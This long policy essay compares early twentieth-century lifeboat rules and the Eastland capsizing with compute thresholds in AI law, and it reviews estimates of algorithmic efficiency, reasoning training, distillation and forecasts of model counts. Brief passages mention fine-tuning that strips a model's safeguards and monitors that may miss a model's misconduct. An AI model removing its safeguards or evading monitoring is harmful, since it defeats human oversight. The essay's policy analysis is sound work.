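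The British Act was due to take effect on 1 July 1915, but a month earlier the government postponed it to January 1916, according to Hansard (1915). The minister responsible, Walter Runciman, said in Hansard's *Safety of life at sea* that new passenger ships would meet the convention's standard wherever practicable. Each postponement could last no more than a year, and the government kept renewing it for a decade after the war. An order printed in The London Gazette (1928) postponed the Act again, to January 1930.

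Sources differ on whether the convention ever came into force. The parliamentary treaty record gives a date of 1 July 1915, but *History of life-saving appliances requirements*, from the United Nations shipping agency IMO, states that the war prevented it. The difference was small in practice. The Spectator's *Safety at Sea* (1929) called the convention "both ineffective and out of date" and reported that none of the ratifying states had enforced all of it.

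Progress therefore depended on national rules. According to Hansard, the Board of Trade had issued draft rules by October 1912, more than a year before the conference met. Even the principle of boats for everyone was still disputed. The Spectator described one school that supported it and another that preferred only as many boats as a crew could be certain of launching, since on a large ship the rest might be out of reach in an emergency. By then the Board of Trade reportedly believed that boats for all were feasible.

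### How tacit acceptance works

Eighteen countries signed a replacement convention in May 1929, and further replacements followed in 1948, 1960 and 1974. Replacing a whole treaty to change a technical rule is slow. The countries behind the 1960 version meant to keep it current with amendments, but WMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960 and* records that the procedure was too slow for amendments to take effect within a reasonable time.

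Under the 1960 convention, an amendment needed formal acceptance from two-thirds of the member governments. A government with no objection still had to take the amendment through its own ministries or parliament, and until it did, its inaction had the same effect as a refusal. As more countries joined, an amendment needed more acceptances.

The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as consent. Article VIII sets out the procedure for most of the technical rules:

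1. A government proposes an amendment, and IMO circulates it to the members at least six months before they consider it.
2. The member governments adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, usually in IMO's Maritime Safety Committee.
3. A period for objections begins. It normally lasts two years and can't be shorter than one.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the member governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it counts as accepted.
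5. Six months later it takes effect for every member that did not object.

Governments and shipyards know the date in advance. IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* credits the procedure with the many updates since, and the 1974 convention is still the one in force. The procedure did not apply to the treaty itself, which needed ordinary ratification and did not come into force until May 1980.

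Tacit acceptance only helps once somebody has proposed an amendment. The Board of Trade had a similar domestic procedure before 1912 and still did not change the lifeboat table. Anyone copying the maritime procedure into AI law, where regulators also have powers of revision, would need to add something that forces a proposal, such as a fixed review date.

### The Eastland

On 24 July 1915, the excursion steamer Eastland rolled over at its dock in the Chicago River, three weeks after its owners had added lifeboats and rafts. More than 2,500 people were aboard, most of them on a company outing, and 844 died.

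American lifeboat rules had begun to change as soon as the Titanic sank. In an April 1912 circular, the Steamboat Inspection Service, the federal agency that licensed passenger ships, told inspectors to base lifeboat space on passenger capacity instead of gross tonnage (Christensen 2015, *Remembering The Eastland*). The Eastland did not have enough boats and rafts for her limit of 2,200 passengers, so the limit fell to 2,000 for the 1913 season.

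Congress went further with the Seamen's Act, which President Wilson signed in March 1915. It required lifeboats for 75 per cent of a vessel's passengers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania*. The Act would not take effect until November, but the Eastland's owners feared another cut in the ship's capacity limit, so in early July they added three lifeboats and six rafts, weighing an estimated 10 to 14 tons, to its top deck. An inspector then raised the limit to 2,500 passengers and 70 crew.

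An owner can comply with a passenger limit based on lifeboats by carrying fewer people or more equipment. The Eastland's owners added boats and rafts, and were then permitted to carry 500 more passengers than in 1913. At about 150 pounds each, those passengers would weigh about 37 tons, well over twice as much as the added boats and rafts.

In *Eastland* (1995), the historian George Hilton put much of the blame on these additions, arguing that the safety measures that followed the Titanic had made a badly designed ship top-heavy. His argument depends on metacentric height, the distance from a ship's centre of gravity up to the point around which it pivots as it starts to lean. Weight placed high in the ship reduces this distance, so the ship returns upright less strongly. Hilton wrote that a ship like the Eastland, whose passengers moved about a good deal, would normally have had a metacentric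 height of two to four feet when fully loaded. Smithsonian magazine reports that successive changes had left the Eastland with four inches by 24 July.

The timing also supports his argument. According to a summary of the book from Menrva Books (1996), the ship capsized the first time she carried her new full load.

The courts reached a different conclusion. *The Eastland* (FitzHenry, 1935), a federal appeals ruling, upheld findings that the ship was seaworthy and that her engineer had caused the disaster by mishandling the water in her ballast tanks. The ruling is weaker evidence than it looks, because the case concerned whether the owners could limit their liability to victims' families, and the appeal judges had to accept the earlier findings of fact if any substantial evidence supported them. But within weeks of the capsizing, Marine Review (1915) had also pointed to the ballast, reporting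 that the tanks were probably empty or nearly so and that competent authorities did not think the number of passengers had much to do with the disaster.

The Eastland's history makes it harder to blame the lifeboats alone. She nearly capsized in July 1904 with about 3,000 people aboard, years before the Titanic sank. In the spring of 1915, her owners also laid 30 to 60 tons of concrete on two of her decks. The concrete weighed several times as much as the new boats and rafts, though it sat lower in the ship. The Shipyard Blog's *Did the Titanic Help Sink the Eastland?* accepts that the boats were the final trigger but argues that blaming the Seamen's Act oversimplifies what happened.

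Empty ballast tanks and heavy upper decks both raise a ship's centre of gravity, so the two explanations are compatible. A ship with only four inches to spare could not tolerate much of either. Hilton is very probably right that the added equipment contributed, but it is much less certain that the Eastland would have stayed upright that morning without it.

Some retellings overstate the convention's effect on the Eastland. Lochbaum's *What is the “Eastland Phenomena”?* uses the ship's name for safety measures that unintentionally reduce safety, and gives further examples from nuclear power plants. The idea is useful, but Lochbaum attributes the extra boats to the SOLAS convention and says the ship had lifeboat places for everyone. The convention did not cover a trip from Chicago to Indiana, and the United States had not ratified it. Christensen puts the capacity of the ship's boats and rafts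 at 776 people, about 30 per cent of those it could carry. That was still a large improvement on 1903, when it had boats for 120 people and a licence for 2,800 passengers.

In December 1913 A. A. Schantz, an executive of another Great Lakes shipping line, warned a Senate committee that the bill would make ships top-heavy and probably capsize one. Few legislators listened, perhaps because he had an obvious interest in avoiding the expense. The Inspection Service could not have checked his claim, because it had no power to require stability tests. One of its district supervisors also told the Secretary of Commerce that his staff could not calculate a ship's metacentric height even if the government ordered them to.

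The test was not difficult. Within two weeks of the disaster, Chicago required it for large lake steamers, and a naval engineer tried it on the Christopher Columbus by piling 7,500 sandbags, each weighing 100 pounds, on one side of the ship's upper decks. The ship leaned 12 degrees, which the experts aboard considered a success. A 1917 Act gave senior inspectors the power to cut a ship's passenger limit and required their approval for any increase.

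The law was only partly hurried. It came nearly three years after the Titanic sank, so lawmakers had time to hear the objection. They still increased the weight on old ships without assigning anyone to check whether those ships could bear it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Article XL worked in principle because it was based on the number of people it was meant to protect, which the crew could know before the ship left. Two federal inspectors counted people at the Eastland's gangway. As ships took on more people, they needed more places under the same wording. The rule was not adaptive, in the sense that nobody had to revise it and it contained no formula for revising itself. It also did not depend on any test of what a ship could do.

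AI law has no obvious equivalent to the number of people aboard a ship. The closest literal match is the number of users, which the EU already uses as a threshold for online platforms. It suits harms to the users themselves, such as bad medical advice. But the laws with compute thresholds are mainly concerned with disasters whose victims may never have used the model. One person with a model's help might make a pathogen that kills thousands of strangers. User numbers are also unknown until release, unlike the number of people boarding a ship.

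Counting everyone at risk, rather than only users, does not help either. A pandemic would put nearly the whole population at risk whichever model was responsible, so a regulator could not use the count to decide which models need attention.

A more promising count is the number of AI agents a company runs at once. A rule could forbid a company from running more agents than it can monitor, much as Article XL forbids a ship from carrying more people than its boats can hold. The company would know the number in advance, and the duty would grow with use. The rule would be sensible for some purposes, but a place in a lifeboat offers about the same protection on any ship, whereas a monitor that catches one model's misconduct may miss another's. A single unmonitored copy could also cause great harm, and the rule would do nothing about a stolen model running elsewhere.

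Lifeboats limit deaths after a ship has failed, and the requirement can be counted as one place per person. Most duties in AI law are meant to prevent failure through testing, security and risk assessment, and nobody can say how much testing a model needs. The closer maritime parallel is the convention's rule on watertight bulkheads, which required builders to work out how much flooding a particular hull would survive. That rule was more like a capability test than a head count. It was possible because naval architects could calculate the answer from a ship's plans, which AI developers cannot yet do from a model's design.

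The ships are more useful as a warning about how a proxy fails, and the Eastland shows that fixing the proxy carries risks too. If a legislature reacted to an AI disaster by cutting its compute threshold to a tenth, many more developers would have to file reports, but the agency receiving those reports might be no better able to judge them than the Steamboat Inspection Service was to judge stability.

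The AI problem is harder in one respect, because the same amount of training compute can produce a more capable model as training methods improve. A ton of shipping enclosed the same volume in 1914 as in 1894, so the Board could have repaired much of its table by adding rows for larger ships. Adding rows above 10^26 would cover the largest AI models, but a dangerous model could still fall below the lowest row.

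## How AI capability comes apart from training compute

Until about 2022, developers usually compared language models by their number of parameters, and larger models were generally better. That year the AI company DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Its earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. The two training runs took similar amounts of compute by the usual formula, roughly 6 × 10^23 operations for Chinchilla and 5 × 10^23 for Gopher, yet Chinchilla did better on most tests. A safety rule for models with more than 100 billion parameters would have covered Gopher but not Chinchilla.

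Parameter counts became harder to interpret as developers adopted "mixture of experts" designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, and only those 3 billion go into the formula for training compute. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, compared it with Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had released seven and a half months earlier and which uses all of its 72 billion parameters for every token. The newer model scored higher, although it has fewer parameters and needed only about a tenth as much training compute. A regulator who ranked the two models by either measure would have put them in the wrong order.

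### The efficiency formula

Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute buys, rises as developers find better methods and better data. Suppose it improves by a factor of g each year. A capability that once needed T operations of training compute then needs, after t years:

T / g^t

President Biden's executive order set its threshold of 10^26 operations on 30 October 2023, about 3.1 years before December 2026. For two plausible values of g, the same capability would now need:

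g = 3: 10^26 ÷ 3^3.1 ≈ 3 × 10^24

g = 10: 10^26 ÷ 10^3.1 ≈ 8 × 10^22

The first result is about a third of the EU's threshold, and the second is below the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler put the price of a 10^26 run at about $70 million. At that rate, the two smaller runs would cost about $2.3 million and $56,000.

The $56,000 figure doesn't show that anyone can now train a dangerous model for that amount. Nobody had trained a model with 10^26 operations in October 2023, so nobody knew what such a model could do, and the order's drafters had no evidence that danger began at that scale. The formula also makes the doubtful assumptions that g is the same every year and for training runs of every size. It still gives a rough idea of how quickly the capability achievable at a fixed threshold rises. The American and European thresholds differ by a factor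 of ten, and efficiency gains would make up that difference in about two years if g is 3, one year if g is 10, and less than seven months if g is 60.

### Why estimates of g run from 3 to 60

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of published estimates in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The top of that range can't have applied throughout the past three years at every scale. If it had, a capability that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would now need about 3 × 10^20, which a single A100 processor could perform in eleven days.

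Most researchers estimate g from records of existing models. They need each model's release date, a measure of its capability, and its training compute, which developers often keep secret. One method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the required compute fell. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, describes this as drawing lines on a graph. Each line often has only a handful of models on it.

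The other method fits an equation to many models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines the results of different tests into a single scale of capability, C, and assumes that

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises as compute grows, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Models of one family share much the same methods, so comparing them gives k. Once k is known, the equation gives b for every other model. If b then rises by Δb in a year, the improvement is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(Δb/k), and that factor is g. A small error in k therefore makes a large difference to g, and Scher objects that the study took k from just 12 models, all of them from Meta's Llama series.

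The table lists the main estimates as Epoch AI and Scher report them. The first two come from Ho and colleagues (2024) and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

| Estimate | What it covers | Central value of g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining only, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 2 to 50 |
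| The same study, lines on a graph | Mostly pretraining | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| The same study, simpler regression | Mostly pretraining | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, median across capability levels | 2023 to 2025, with some later training | 16 | about 2 to 30,000 across levels |
| Scher, weighted mean across levels | 2023 to 2025, with some later training | 57 | as above |
| Epoch AI, overall judgment, February 2026 | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

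The estimates differ partly because researchers measured different things. The 2024 study measured pretraining alone, over a period that mostly predates ChatGPT. Scher measured catch-up, which is how soon someone can match an existing model with less compute. Catching up is easier than leading because the follower knows the goal is reachable, may have read how the leader got there, and can train on the leading model's output. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for a threshold meant to identify dangerous models, because it determines how soon smaller training runs can reproduce a dangerous capability.

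Scher's figure of 60 is still hard to defend as a general rate. It is a weighted average across capability levels, with weights Scher chose by judgment, and one level contributes a rate of 30,000-fold a year. The first model to reach that level was Grok 3, which xAI had trained with an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, by Scher's estimate, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. A commenter argued that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Scher removed both and got 44 instead of 57, with the median unchanged at 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter also pointed out that developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks and let them reason for longer before answering, which makes their training look more efficient than it was. Their forecasts were still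 fairly close. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model, and the commenter's forecast implied a 13-fold fall.

The low estimates agree less than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, all between about 3 and 4. One is Epoch AI's earlier estimate for training compute, and another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third, from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), measures how fast the price of running models has fallen, not training compute.

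Another weakness of the equations is that they usually assume all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the equations attribute some of the methods' effect to compute and underestimate g. If developers with little compute have the best methods, the equations overestimate it. Epoch AI's author accepts that this bias could be large enough to undermine one of his estimates. His best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50, and he adds that his guess might change from one day to the next. A value of 3 is probably too low for catch-up today, because it leaves out the later stages of training, where developers have recently made large gains. The evidence doesn't narrow the value down much further.

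### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula treats an improvement in methods as equally useful in every training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested that assumption by training models of different sizes using both the older LSTM design and the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 operations, about the largest scale the study considers, the Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

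By this account, most measured progress came from the move to Transformers and the better balance of parameters and data that Chinchilla introduced, two changes whose value grows with scale. A version of the study for the 2026 ICML conference attributes close to 90 per cent of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent changes. The many smaller refinements of those years added little, and small models progressed much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. The study's main weakness is that its experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so its conclusions about 10^23 operations extrapolate at least five orders of magnitude beyond the data.

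Later experiments also found slow progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's public training methods with each year's public training data, from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two factors multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, slightly less than doubling each year. Patel and Han used only public methods and data and scored the models on fairly easy tests, so leading companies may have done better.

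Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture-of-experts designs might make a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. With gains like these, the simple formula needs a correction. If G(F) is the efficiency gain for a run of F operations, the compute now needed for a capability that once took T operations is the value of F for which

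F × G(F) = T

The relevant gain is the one at the smaller run's scale, where it is lower. The figure of 8 × 10^22 above may therefore be too low, and a capability may stay out of reach of small training runs for longer than a single value of g suggests. Because the gain grows with scale, developers with the largest runs also benefit most from new methods.

AI capabilities kept improving during the year before February 2026 although training compute grew little, so Epoch AI doubts that scale alone explains this progress. It thinks better data is the more likely cause, and good data can help small models too.

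### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, which it had previously kept secret. This is a measure of a model's prediction error on unseen text. The figures appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt the measure as a common basis for safety standards. Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plotted the loss of the models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

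The sharp fall in loss does not give a value for g, because a developer can reduce loss by using more compute or by using it better, and a graph of loss against time cannot separate the two. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, in spring 2026, applied two years of accumulated research to larger runs all at once. If so, the graph shows one company catching up, and the faster rate may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also cautions that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the scores.

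The earlier, flatter part of the graph matters more for compute thresholds. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining loss despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from what the company did after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability.

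A limit based on loss, Pachocki's measure, would fix one fault of compute thresholds because it would account for more efficient pretraining, which lowers loss. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes one drawback of such a limit, which is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. This later stage of training rewards good answers and teaches a model to solve science problems and write code.

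### Capability from outside pretraining

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to a 2025 essay that Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. A developer could therefore estimate the total from pretraining alone with little error. Then OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

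The essay compares o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. In 2024 results, scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard competition mathematics. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and using the same amount for more pretraining would hardly have changed the scores. OpenAI has not published the compute figures or confirmed which model o1 came from. The numbers are firmer for an early 2025 result, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent with reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

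In 2025 Epoch AI found that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training can't keep growing that fast once it takes up most of the budget. But Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pretraining alone because later training added only about 1 per cent, and this growth removes that reason.

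Later figures show the same change across the industry. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For models without reasoning, the rate is 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress and found that three of them rose two to three times as fast after reasoning models arrived. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on how models are used, which training compute does not measure.

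Longer reasoning shifts some of the computation needed for a good answer from training to use. In Scher's comparison, the newer Qwen model used a tenth of the training compute but cost more to run on the same tests because it wrote much more before answering. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks was rising between 3- and 18-fold a year, partly for this reason. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 by making many attempts at a problem or reasoning at greater length, though these numbers are illustrative, not measured. The user must pay for the extra computation every time, which limits how widely the ability can be used but does little to stop someone who needs it only once.

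According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the underlying compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from the compute used to train another model, because imitating a larger "teacher" takes much less compute than learning the same things from raw text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3 per cent of the compute. Meta trained the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models this way, from a larger one called Behemoth. A developer can also have a strong model write training material for a weaker one, as Microsoft did when it used GPT-4o to write material for phi-4. Generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4. Some developers also train separate "reward models" to grade answers during reinforcement learning,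 which takes more compute, and the grader's quality affects what the finished model can do.

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous with very little compute. Ansari notes that it can remove a model's built-in safeguards. The model may then be much more likely to help with something harmful, even though it is hardly more capable than before.

Agent tools can make a model more capable without additional training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code connects a language model to a programmer's files and lets it run commands, so it can complete work that the model alone could not. In Epoch AI's comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher with tools than without them, with the same training compute in both cases.

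A limit on pretraining alone would also give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, as Lorica reports Anthropic warning.

### What each law counts

The laws differ in how much of this computation they include. The table's sources are Epoch AI for the American executive order, the European Commission's guidelines for the EU, the text of SB 53 for California, and Ansari for how the first two treat inference. New York uses California's definition, and Illinois has a very similar one.

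| Where the capability comes from | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Producing synthetic training data | No | Yes, if the data are private | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No | Developer may leave it out | Not mentioned |
| Reasoning and repeated attempts in use | No | No | No |
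| Agent tools | No | No | No |

Including reinforcement learning in the total solves only part of the problem. All three laws count every operation equally, but in the o1 example an operation spent on reinforcement learning added far more capability than one spent on further pretraining. Two models with the same total can therefore have very different capabilities. Lawmakers could periodically lower the threshold to offset improvements in pretraining, but Epoch AI doubts that this would be enough now, because developers keep changing the mix of methods and nobody understands well how much each contributes.

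In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If that is right by California's method of counting, most of those models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model, so duties such as incident reporting don't apply to them.

The statement did not name the models, give their totals or explain how compute was counted. A hypothetical model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would be below the 10^26 threshold if its developer counted only pretraining, but above it under California's law, which counts both. Because the statement said only "most", readers can't tell whether Anthropic's strongest model was below the threshold, which would matter more than the number of models that were. A total under 10^26 could also be several times the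 EU's threshold of 10^25. The disclosure is good evidence that a leading developer can release many models in a year without reaching 10^26, but much weaker evidence about how capable a model below that threshold can be.

### Hooker's critique

In 2024, Heim and Koessler were partly answering Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere. In Ansari's summary, Hooker argued that thresholds depend on a stable relationship between training compute and capability that the evidence does not support, and that they leave out what people can get out of a model after training. Hooker also denied that more compute always means more risk.

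Hooker has been largely right on the first point. Reasoning models appeared within months of the critique and improved as it described, through methods that add much capability for little training compute. Ansari, writing in September 2026, goes further and calls the idea that training compute determines capability false at the frontier. That is fair if "determines" means that nothing else affects capability, but Epoch AI still considers pretraining compute a primary driver.

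California, New York and Illinois have all adopted thresholds since Hooker wrote. Researchers have mostly settled on a position between the two sides. Ansari finds broad agreement that training compute is useful for an initial selection of models but inadequate as a whole regulatory system. Heim and Koessler proposed using it that way from the start. The remaining disagreement is over how many dangerous models the initial selection would miss, and nobody has a good estimate.

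### Who is ahead and what is dangerous

Defenders of compute thresholds have a good reply to much of this evidence. Large developers can use better training methods too, so these methods also raise what the largest runs can achieve. Suppose one developer trains with 10^26 operations and another with 10^24, using the same methods. If g is 10, a year later they can achieve with the same compute what would previously have taken 10^27 and 10^25 operations. The first developer still has a hundred times as much effective compute as the second. In the equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, b rises equally for both, and the difference in capability stays at k log 100. If new methods work best at large scale, the leader's advantage grows.

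Epoch AI made a version of this argument in 2025, expecting the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend the most on compute. If so, a threshold could still work as a first filter and give some warning. When a large run first produces a dangerous capability, the formula gives the time before a run with a hundredth of the compute can match it. That is about four years if g is 3, two years if g is 10, and a little over one year if g is 60. Governments could use that time to improve their defences if somebody tests the large model and recognises the danger.

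The reply holds only if developers use similar methods, and they don't always. Many observers think that xAI and Meta used very large amounts of compute on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B to make up for less efficient training. A ranking by compute places such models too high. Distillation weakens the reply only partly, because someone must first train the teacher model, which may itself be above the threshold. But that helps a regulator little if a foreign company owns the teacher or if its developer has already published it for anyone to download.

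A more serious limit is that some dangers do not depend on how a model compares with others. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it can still do so after better models appear. It becomes less dangerous only if society's defences improve, for instance through better screening of DNA orders. Barnett therefore concludes that governments using a threshold to prevent such models would have to keep lowering it as training became more efficient. They would also have to monitor ever smaller groups of processors, and the approach would fail altogether if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

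A regulator who wants to cover only the leading models would have to raise the threshold instead. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that the largest training runs were growing fourfold a year. If that rate has continued, a threshold set at 10^26 in October 2023 would now need to be about 7 × 10^27 to keep the same position relative to those runs. A regulator who wants to keep covering the same capability would need to lower it to about 3 × 10^24, using the cautious value of 3 for g. That is less than a two-thousandth of the higher threshold.

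## How growth fills the category above the line

Lawmakers chose thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 training operations to single out a few exceptional models. Each year computing gets cheaper and AI companies have more money to spend on it, so ordinary models begin to pass the same thresholds.

### What a 10^25 run costs

In March 2024, between the political agreement on the EU's AI Act and its formal adoption, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out the price of reaching each threshold. Clark assumed that a developer rents Nvidia H100 processors at $2 an hour, that each can perform about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second, and that training uses 40 per cent of that capacity:

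2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18 operations per processor-hour

10^25 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 3.47 million processor-hours

3.47 million × $2 ≈ $6.9 million

Clark added 50% to cover crashed training runs and cluster breakdowns, bringing the estimate to $10.4 million. That figure seems about right. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $37 million at Clark's rate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put that model's cost at "a few $10M's".

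Hardware has improved since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Over the 2.7 years to December 2026, that would cut the price roughly in half:

$10.4 million ÷ 1.3^2.7 ≈ $5.1 million

This projection is based on the purchase price of chips. Rental prices may have fallen more slowly, because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

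Budgets have grown far more than prices have fallen. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A 10^25 run at Clark's price would have equaled about nine days of the company's 2023 spending, while a run at the projected price would equal little more than an hour of its present spending. A run of that size is now a minor expense for a large AI company, though a university group would still struggle to find $5 million.

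### Two forecasts

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will have passed each training compute threshold by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning worked mainly from Epoch AI's database of notable models, using releases from 2017 to 2023 to build scenarios for how each later year's releases would be spread across levels of training compute. They then counted the models above each threshold in each scenario. With 90 per cent confidence for each range, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with each year adding more models than the year before.

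The number of models above a fixed threshold grows at an increasing rate because most training runs are much smaller than the largest. Epoch AI found that releases since 2010 have followed a fairly consistent pattern, with a few models near the largest size and many far below it. It also found that the largest run was growing about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be only about a tenth of the largest after eighteen months and a hundredth after three years. By then, it will be low enough for many of the smaller runs to exceed it.

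Kumar and Manning also tested a frontier-relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run so far. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, their median forecast is only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan for that number, but it would hold steady only if the industry stayed about as concentrated as it has been, because a moving threshold also covers more models when more companies can afford to train near the frontier.

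Epoch AI made its own forecast in May 2025. Its median scenario assumes that each year investment in the largest training cluster grows about threefold, price-performance improves 1.3-fold and the longest runs get about 13 per cent longer. Multiplied together, these come close to the 4.6-fold trend. The forecast then applies the historical spread of sizes to a rising number of notable models and counts those above each threshold. The conservative scenario assumes that investment levels off after disappointing progress, and the aggressive one assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

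| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Of those, models above a tenth of the largest run | Total above 10^26 by 2027 | Total above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

The frontier-relative counts in the fourth column are uncertain. Epoch AI had to assume these numbers because the historical trend is weak, and its scenarios range from 3 models to 56.

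The two forecasts for 10^26 are broadly compatible. Epoch AI's median passes 80 models by 2028, so by the end of that year it would probably be in the upper part of Kumar and Manning's range. Because both forecasts rely on the same database, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. Both also depend on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, and a law that counted every released version would cover many more models.

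Raising the threshold would delay the problem only briefly. In Epoch AI's median scenario, models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year later than those above 10^26, and more than 100 models exceed 10^27 by 2030.

### The count so far

Many models already exceed the threshold of 10^23 operations that the EU now uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Epoch AI found only two models above it in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone. By May 2025 there were at least 324.

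Epoch AI's public list, which ends around mid-2025, names 33 models estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. It inferred many of the compute figures from benchmark scores. When it tried that method on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of that size could move several models across the threshold.

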